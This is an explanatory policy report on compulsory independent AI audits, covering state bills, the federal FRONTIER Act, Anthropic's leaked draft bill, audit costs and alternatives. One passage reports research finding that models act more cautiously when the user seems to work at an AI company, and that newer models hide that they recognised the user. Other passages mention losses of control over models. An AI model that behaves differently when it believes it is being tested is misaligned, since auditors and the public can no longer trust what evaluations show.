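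Business groups' main objection is that AI auditing is not yet an established profession. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted properly credentialed auditors, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. The committee's staff largely agreed, concluding that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply and how auditors are held accountable.

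However, the groups wrote that letter to oppose AB 1405, the bill to register auditors. The Chamber also objected to SB 813's proposal for a seven-member commission to set standards, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, another trade group, opposed the bill partly because California's standards might conflict with other states'. Each objection is reasonable, but a legislature that accepted them all could wait a long time. The EU is still waiting for its own AI standards, which were due in April 2025.

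Regulators can write standards themselves when the question is narrow. New York City defined the impact ratio in its rules, and China's standard specifies sample sizes and pass marks. Both have faults, but they give auditors something definite to calculate. Nobody can yet write a similar formula for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. The lack of standards therefore justifies caution about what frontier audits can prove, but it is a weak reason not to audit hiring tools.

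### Too few people can do the work

The Illinois law drew this complaint almost immediately. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objected that the statute requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist".

Auditing frontier AI takes many kinds of expert. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. For example, a team can't audit the training if none of its members understand how the developer trains its models.

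Counts of auditors vary widely because they cover different work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Brundage and colleagues count only people who evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and estimate that there are a few hundred. The shortage mostly affects frontier audits because they can require expertise in fields such as virology, which a statistician doesn't need to check a hiring tool's selection rates.

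Frontier audits are also few, because the laws cover only a handful of developers. If ten companies each needed a team of eight, they would need 80 auditors in total. That is a small profession, but it would take a large share of today's specialists away from other safety work. *AI Audits*, a policy memo from late 2025, suggests dividing the work. A large accounting firm would lead the audit and sign the report, specialists in frontier models would judge the technical evidence, and a security firm would check the company's defences.

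The shortage of auditors is partly due to the lack of a mandate. Few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for outside assurance is low and that assessors struggle to get access to the systems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they test. A legal duty with a few years' notice would give assessors a more predictable income, but the risk of dependence would remain if the companies still chose and paid them.

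### Models change faster than auditors work

If a developer releases a new version of its model every two months and has one audit a year, the auditor will test only one of the six versions that customers use that year. The developer may have withdrawn that version by the time the report comes out.

Legislators can reduce this timing problem by linking audits to changes instead of the calendar. *AI Audits* suggests letting regulators order an outside evaluation after a major gain in capability, a material change in a model's design or use, a safety incident, or evidence that others can't reproduce the developer's tests. Commercial auditors are also adapting. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from an accountants' association and an AI certification company that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. An audit of how a company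 makes decisions also stays useful for longer than a test of one model.

A harder problem is that some models change their behaviour according to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the models tended to reason longer and answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

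An auditor could therefore see more careful behavior from the model than the public does. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's outputs when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they happen. He says the field doesn't know how to solve this, and more frequent audits wouldn't solve it.

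### What would audits cost?

Few auditors publish their prices, but some official estimates exist. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission, which was proposing the law, forecast that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, or about 2% to 4% of the price of an average €170,000 system. Meeting the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000. A supporting study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, so a company without one could spend far more on preparing for an audit than on the audit itself.

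Frontier audits cost more in total but little compared with the developers' revenue. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year's work for one person, and its shorter investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing. Each covered only a few questions, so an audit of a whole company would cost much more. But even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by Illinois law 1% of its revenue.

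Small companies have a better case, because much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the customer's size. If auditing a hiring tool cost $15,000, that would be 0.15% of yearly revenue for a vendor with $10 million and 10% for a start-up with $150,000. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, accepts that expensive audits could shut smaller firms out, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

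Illinois and California exempt companies below a revenue threshold. This protects start-ups but not the people their products affect, because a three-person company can sell a tool that rejects as many applicants as a large vendor's. A vendor can also buy one audit and share it among its customers, as New York City allows. This is much cheaper than separate audits, but pooled results can hide discrimination at one employer.

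Companies that operate in several states also worry about paying for the same work repeatedly. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. *AI Audits* argues that a developer could keep one file of evidence, based on the report the EU's code of practice already asks for, and have one yearly audit that satisfies every state. The Illinois and Michigan bills that the memo compared had nearly identical audit clauses, and a single audit would be harder if states wrote conflicting definitions.

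Enforcing an audit mandate also costs the regulator money. The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 received no new resources for the work, and the state Comptroller later found its enforcement ineffective.

### Alternatives to compulsory audits

Governments can test models themselves. Unlike private auditors, they don't depend on fees from the developer, and they may have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested frontier models by agreement with their developers.

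The June 2026 executive order extended this approach by letting companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). President Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

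Such testing depends on the companies' consent and the government's priorities. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order to a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The public may also learn little from the reviews. Officials finished the rules for the reviews by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a September letter from a coalition of advocates, asked the president to publish them.

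Governments can also do their own testing alongside private audits. In a position statement for the European think tank interface, Lisa Soder recommends that the EU pay to develop a market of outside assessors and consider more government testing. Even a well-funded national institute is unlikely to examine thousands of hiring tools.

Regulators can instead make companies disclose information and leave it to journalists and researchers to find the faults. This has worked before. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, American Airlines' booking system in the 1980s listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the reason for building the system, and regulations followed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminals will reoffend.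 In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's tool for cropping photographs favoured white faces, which the company later confirmed. Anyone could see the outputs in the airline and Twitter cases, but outsiders can't see how a hiring tool ranks applicants.

Lawsuits have the same weakness, because people rarely sue over discrimination they can't see. They are also a poor deterrent to the largest harms, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) concluded that the riskiest systems might need independent evaluation. Its *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* records that the people it consulted disagreed about whether this should be compulsory.

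### How audit clauses disappeared from bills

Legislators in California and New York have repeatedly proposed independent audits of AI, and most of the proposals failed.

| Bill | Proposed audit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024), frontier models | Yearly from 2026 | The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed the whole bill |
| California SB 53 (2025), frontier models | Yearly from 2030 | The legislature removed the audit, and the rest became law |
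| New York RAISE Act (2025), frontier models | Yearly | The legislature removed the audit, and the rest became law |
| California SB 243 (2025), companion chatbots | Regular | The legislature removed the audit, and the rest became law |
| California AB 1064 (2025), children's chatbots | Regular, in one version | The governor vetoed the bill |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026), frontier models | Yearly from 2028 | Became law with the audit |
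| California SB 1119 (2026), children's chatbots | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 | Became law with the audit |

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and could give the public a "false sense of security". He didn't single out the bill's audit requirement.

The legislature deleted the audit duty from the next attempt, SB 53, on 2 September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. The deleted text also specified auditors' qualifications, gave them the right to see all necessary materials and required a summary for the attorney general. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement between drafts A6453-A and A6453-B, along with requirements for a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor.

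*AI Audits* attributes these changes to a wish for "smoother passage", without naming who asked for them. It adds that the lighter versions were easier to implement and less risky for trade secrets. These are reasons to prefer a bill without an audit, but they don't show that an audit would have been impossible. California had allowed more than four years for auditors and standards to develop, over twice as long as Illinois later allowed.

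Illinois also settled for a later start than some of its legislators wanted. An earlier state bill, HB 3506, would have required yearly audits from 2026, according to *AI Audits*.

The companies have also changed their position. In 2024 Anthropic supported third-party testing but wanted industry, government and academics to develop it gradually, because nobody yet knew what standards to use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, as governments require for aircraft. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also backed the Illinois bill. The break-in at Hugging Face came later, so it can't explain their support. Large developers that already work with outside evaluators may have less to lose from a mandate than rivals that don't.

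### Federal pressure on the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but dropped the plan after some Republicans and defenders of states' powers objected. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and some other states were regulating AI anyway.

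The White House has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress did this without adding a federal audit duty, the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first auditor reported. The proposal may also discourage other states from requiring audits, since a legislature has less reason to spend months on a law that Congress may override.

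On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an agreement with six AI companies instead of a federal mandate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their controls, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.

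In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks. They also asked Congress to preserve the states' ability to oversee the AI industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

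Some people who support audits in principle worry that bad ones would do harm. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots, and only one has an audit report. The auditor checked how the vendor protects patients' data but did not test the medical advice. The hospital buys the audited chatbot, although the other gives better advice. Without the report, the hospital might have tested both chatbots.

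Desai warns that customers could mistake a narrow audit report for an endorsement of the whole system. An audit may also protect the company legally, since California lets a court consider one as evidence in lawsuits over harm. Once a company knows what the auditor will check, it has a reason to improve the paperwork instead of the product.

To make this less likely, *AI Audits* recommends that auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and look at results in real use, such as how often incidents happen and how quickly the company detects and fixes them. Reports should also state prominently what the auditor didn't examine. But the objection applies just as much to voluntary audits, where the company is freer to choose a flattering scope. It is a better argument for specifying what an audit must cover than for leaving audits optional, although a weak audit can mislead more people when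 the law requires it.

CDT's warnings about badly designed audit systems imply three conditions for a useful one. Assessors must examine the ways AI is most likely to cause serious harm, which may come from how an organisation uses a model rather than from the model itself. They must cover the harms that most affect people. The system must also protect the public more than it protects the companies.

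New York City's Local Law 144 probably fails all three conditions. It covers few of the tools that influence hiring, ignores age and disability, and lets employers advertise a meaningless audit as proof of fairness. The Illinois law comes closer to meeting the first condition because it covers models that developers use only internally. Whether it meets the third depends largely on how much developers redact.

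### Which obstacles are choices?

It is technically difficult to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, and to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Legislators can't remove these difficulties by passing a law, but they can require auditors to report what tests can show and to state the tests' limits clearly.

A mandate would probably reduce the shortages of auditors and standards, as long as it started late enough for people to prepare. Audits might also become cheaper as auditors reused their methods, though sudden demand for the same few experts could raise prices at first.

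The rest of the explanation is mostly that legislators choose not to require audits. California is the clearest example. Its legislature removed the audit requirement from a chatbot law in 2025, then passed a chatbot law with one in 2026. Auditing methods hadn't improved enough in a year to explain the difference. The second law dealt specifically with children, gave operators time to prepare and temporarily exempted smaller companies, all of which made an audit requirement easier to support.

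Public pressure has also increased. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, and reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a call for independent evaluations. In other industries, governments often acted only after a disaster. The United States made reliability standards for the electricity grid compulsory after the 2003 blackout, and Europe added independent checks of cars on the road after Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, although in both cases the checks were technically possible earlier.

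## What would the proposed mandatory audit regimes require?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would have a federally licensed outside organisation judge whether the largest AI developers' safety plans are good enough. This is a stricter test than the one in Illinois, where the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its plan. Under California's proposed ASSURE Act, the state would choose the evaluators, so developers couldn't pick lenient ones. None of these bills has passed. They all deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, so none would require an audit of the hiring tool.

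| | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | FRONTIER Act, large developers | Anthropic's draft | ASSURE Act (California) | S. 10373 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Developers of frontier models | Over $100 million a year in spending on frontier research and development | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
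| Who picks the assessor? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer, from registered evaluators | The state | The developer, from accredited verifiers only after 2028 |
| What does the assessor examine? | Whether the safety plan and practices are adequate | Whether the developer follows its plan | Models and practices | Not set out in the sponsor's summary | Whether the developer follows its plan, plus its redactions and public statements |
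| Who sees the report? | The Commerce Department in full, the public with redactions | The public with redactions | Commerce hears of imminent risks | Not set out in the sponsor's summary | Officials in full on request, the public in summary |
| What follows a bad result? | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Commerce can ask a court to block the model | Possible emergency orders | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
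| Which laws would it displace? | State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | The same | Much the same, plus state orders suspending a model | None | None |

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same training threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations, and sorts developers by revenue and spending. Those in the "large" tier would have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. This audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the developer again picks the auditor.

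"Very large" developers would have the same yearly audit and would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only employees use, and report at least every six months. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the yearly audit to checking whether an essay answers the question, which takes a glance, and the IVO's assessment to judging the essay's argument, which takes real work.

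In the earlier Illinois example, a developer passed its audit although it had tested its model without web search, which its framework didn't mention. An IVO could report that the framework itself is inadequate.

Under the bill, anyone applying for an IVO licence must submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and the Under Secretary must find every part of that plan adequate. The bill doesn't explicitly require an IVO to test a model's outputs, but an applicant that proposed only to read documents would probably not get a licence.

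Each tier has two thresholds and covers only companies that cross both, so some developers could be left out. A new laboratory that spent $12 billion on a model before selling anything would have no framework or audit duty, only the basic duties to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. King wants crossing either threshold to be enough. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the training threshold but not lower it, although developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

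### How safe is safe enough?

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This definition sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose an IVO thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. If the IVO also expects the model to save 500 lives a year through medical research, the model passes. A second IVO that expects it to save only five lives a year would fail the same model with the same safeguards. Developers tend to be optimistic about what their models will achieve, and an IVO has no obvious way to check a forecast of scientific discoveries.

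The risk is hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the law's passage, and could use them to limit disagreement.

### What happens after a bad assessment

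The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they think excessive.

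However, the bill sets no penalty for having inadequate safeguards. A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a deadline, but not for replying that it disagrees with the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

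The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident, which under the bill includes any loss of control over a model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR had to agree on seven questions with OpenAI before it could investigate. Under this bill, the government could have ordered a licensed organisation to investigate, with a legal right to see unredacted records.

Officials receive less from the lower tier's audit, and the text is inconsistent about how much they should get. One clause entitles them to a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

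### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft's most contentious provision, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this provision, according to King.

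Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. They kept the plan for licensed IVOs but cut most of the nearly 300 pages, including a role for CAISI, the government's testing centre, that came with $100 million a year in funding. They also narrowed the override to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. But they removed its three-year expiry, so the override in the bill has no end date.

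Some critics of the draft praised the new bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quotes him as calling the new bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Trahan's office chose the quotations, so they don't represent all opinions of the bill. Several supporters still wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked for clearer audit provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

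It is unclear which state laws the bill would displace. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules in the three subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King takes this to mean new state laws, a reading supported by the word "new". Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, takes it to include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a reading supported by the word "enforce".

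Suppose the bill became law in March 2027. If Hashim is right, the state duties to report incidents would end immediately, but the federal reporting system might not open until late August. The first compliance audits could come as late as March 2028. The IVO assessments would start later still, because a very large developer has a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If that license were granted in January 2028, the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029.

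### Will Congress pass it?

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to two House committees. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills had reached the House floor. That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Later action on the bill is hard to find.

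If the bill hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. Its chances may improve then, since Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats to control both chambers. But President Trump could still veto it.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would also require developers to undergo outside evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

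According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Bullock expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The draft would also make it harder to block a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would bar states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which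 the FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly do.

Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies" and said it had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, it promised to rewrite the section on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

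There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a Secretary of Commerce who can suspend a company's main product could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim himself attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act lets courts review final orders, but by then the model may have been suspended for weeks. The risk of political abuse is a weaker reason for having no standards for evaluators, although a hostile government could abuse a licensing power too. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

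### Embedded evaluators in California

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act as AB 1. Her office's summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), describes state-assigned evaluators embedded in companies that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because the threshold depends on spending alone, it would include a laboratory with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act misses.

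A California bill would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The bill would also widen the definition of a serious incident to include the summer's losses of control. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

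An evaluator who works inside a company can see a test go wrong on the day it happens, instead of relying on what the company hands over six months later. But evaluators who spend every day with the company's staff may start to think like them, or hope to join them. Having the state assign evaluators, which was part of the package that reduced false reports in Gujarat, addresses this only partly. The state could also move evaluators between companies every year or two, though they would lose some of what they had learned about each one. The summary leaves open who would pay the evaluators, what they could publish and whether they would run their own tests.

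Federal law could override much of the bill. The FRONTIER Act would probably override its provisions on embedded evaluators and incident reports. The Act doesn't mention state orders to suspend a model, so it might leave California's emergency powers in place, but Anthropic's draft would override those too.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and someone independent would verify the figures. The state could then require a minimum share for risk mitigation. The arithmetic would be easy to check, but it would be much harder to tell whether developers had put their computing in the right categories. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is risk mitigation, but training it to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work or product development, and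 a developer close to the minimum would have an obvious reason to call it safety work.

### New York's second attempt

New York's legislature removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it. In May 2026, Senator Gounardes proposed restoring a version of it. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require each large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year.

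This is a compliance audit, but a broader one than in Illinois. The verifier would also report where the framework is too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the findings. If a developer promised "appropriate" testing before each release, an Illinois auditor might accept almost any test. The New York verifier would have to say that the promise needs more detail, though the developer wouldn't have to add any.

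The verifier would publish the summary within 60 days, and the state could inspect the unredacted report. In Illinois, the developer writes the summary, and no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them. After that, they could hire only verifiers accredited by the state, which could ban a verifier's staff from working for developers for a period after leaving. The delay gives the state time to write its rules, which are due by July 2028. The bill went to a Senate committee. New York's two-year legislative term runs through 2026, so Gounardes would have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

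### Competing private regulators

The FRONTIER Act draws on the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI. As King explains, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark proposed these markets in 2023. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals. Officials wouldn't have to rewrite technical rules every time the technology changed.

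Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft, that companies will hire whichever regulator asks the least of them, applies here too. King replies that a licensed IVO has a reputation to protect and could lose its licence for shoddy work. He adds that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But an IVO can be quick and cheap because it checks very little, so competition on speed and price could reward the least thorough IVOs.

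The threat of losing the licence is a better reply, as long as somebody notices the shoddy work. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. If a careless IVO approved a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the IVO would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without one. The FRONTIER Act also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Nobody may be willing to do the work without this protection, but it removes another reason to be careful.

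### An oversight body for auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body to accredit AI auditors and oversee their work, much as the PCAOB does for the accountants who audit listed companies. The FRONTIER Act would give this role to the Under Secretary, who could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. S. 10373 would give a state office a smaller version of this role.

An overseer that rechecks some of an IVO's reports would catch carelessness much sooner than one that waits for a disaster. Suppose an IVO files four careless reports a year and the overseer rechecks a random quarter of all reports. The chance that it rechecks none of the IVO's reports in three years is about 3% (0.75¹²).

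An overseer would need the same scarce experts as the auditors, and might end up staffed by the auditors' friends and former colleagues. But the overseer wouldn't need many people. If eight developers each had two assessments a year, repeating a quarter of them would add four. Hiring from outside the small circle of AI safety specialists would reduce the personal ties. Aviation inspectors or financial auditors, for example, could do much of the work, which is checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A bigger worry may be that the overseer would rarely use its powers, as in Gujarat before the experiment there.

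### Insurers and government buyers

Audits could also become a condition of insurance. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and, because of an audit, the insurer lowers its estimate of the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The expected yearly payout falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer could save up to about $10 million a year in premiums.

Insurers want accurate audits because they pay for mistakes, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would lose the same amount whether an attack caused $1 billion or $100 billion of damage, so it would have little reason to distinguish between the two. A law could require more cover, but insurers may refuse to sell it for risks they can't estimate. Insurance is better suited to frequent, smaller losses. For example, an insurer that covers 500 employers against discrimination claims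 could learn which hiring tools lead to lawsuits and ask for audits of those.

Governments could also refuse to buy AI that no outsider has audited. A state that uses the hiring tool to recruit its own staff could require an output audit in the contract, and the vendor would probably sell the same tool to private employers. This would put no new duty on private companies, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly leaves states free to set rules for their own purchases.

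The main objection to purchasing rules is that a vendor can decline to sell to the government, and those with the worst tools have the most reason to. Large public buyers can make refusal expensive, but they have no such leverage over a vendor whose customers are all private. A vendor can also satisfy a purchasing rule with a certificate that has nothing to do with outputs, unless the contract specifies the test. Government buyers are better placed than most regulators to write that test because they know exactly how they will use the tool.

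### The Paris Call

International commitments are weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A company could decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for its next model without clearly breaking this promise. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

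### Hiring, credit and health

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act counts only large single incidents as catastrophic, which excludes most of the harm that AI could do in ordinary use. If a medical chatbot gave wrong doses that killed 60 patients one at a time over a year, the IVO would have no duty to investigate. A model that led dozens of banks to refuse loans to women would also be outside the IVO's remit.

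The bill leaves states free to regulate how companies use AI, including through civil-rights, consumer and child-protection laws. New York City could keep its bias audits, and California could keep its audits of children's chatbots. California's register of auditors under AB 1405 could also cover hiring or lending if a later state law required compliance audits in those areas.

The hiring tool's maker could build its next version on a model that an IVO has assessed and advertise that version as running on "independently verified AI". The claim would be true even if the IVO had never assessed how the model handles job applications.
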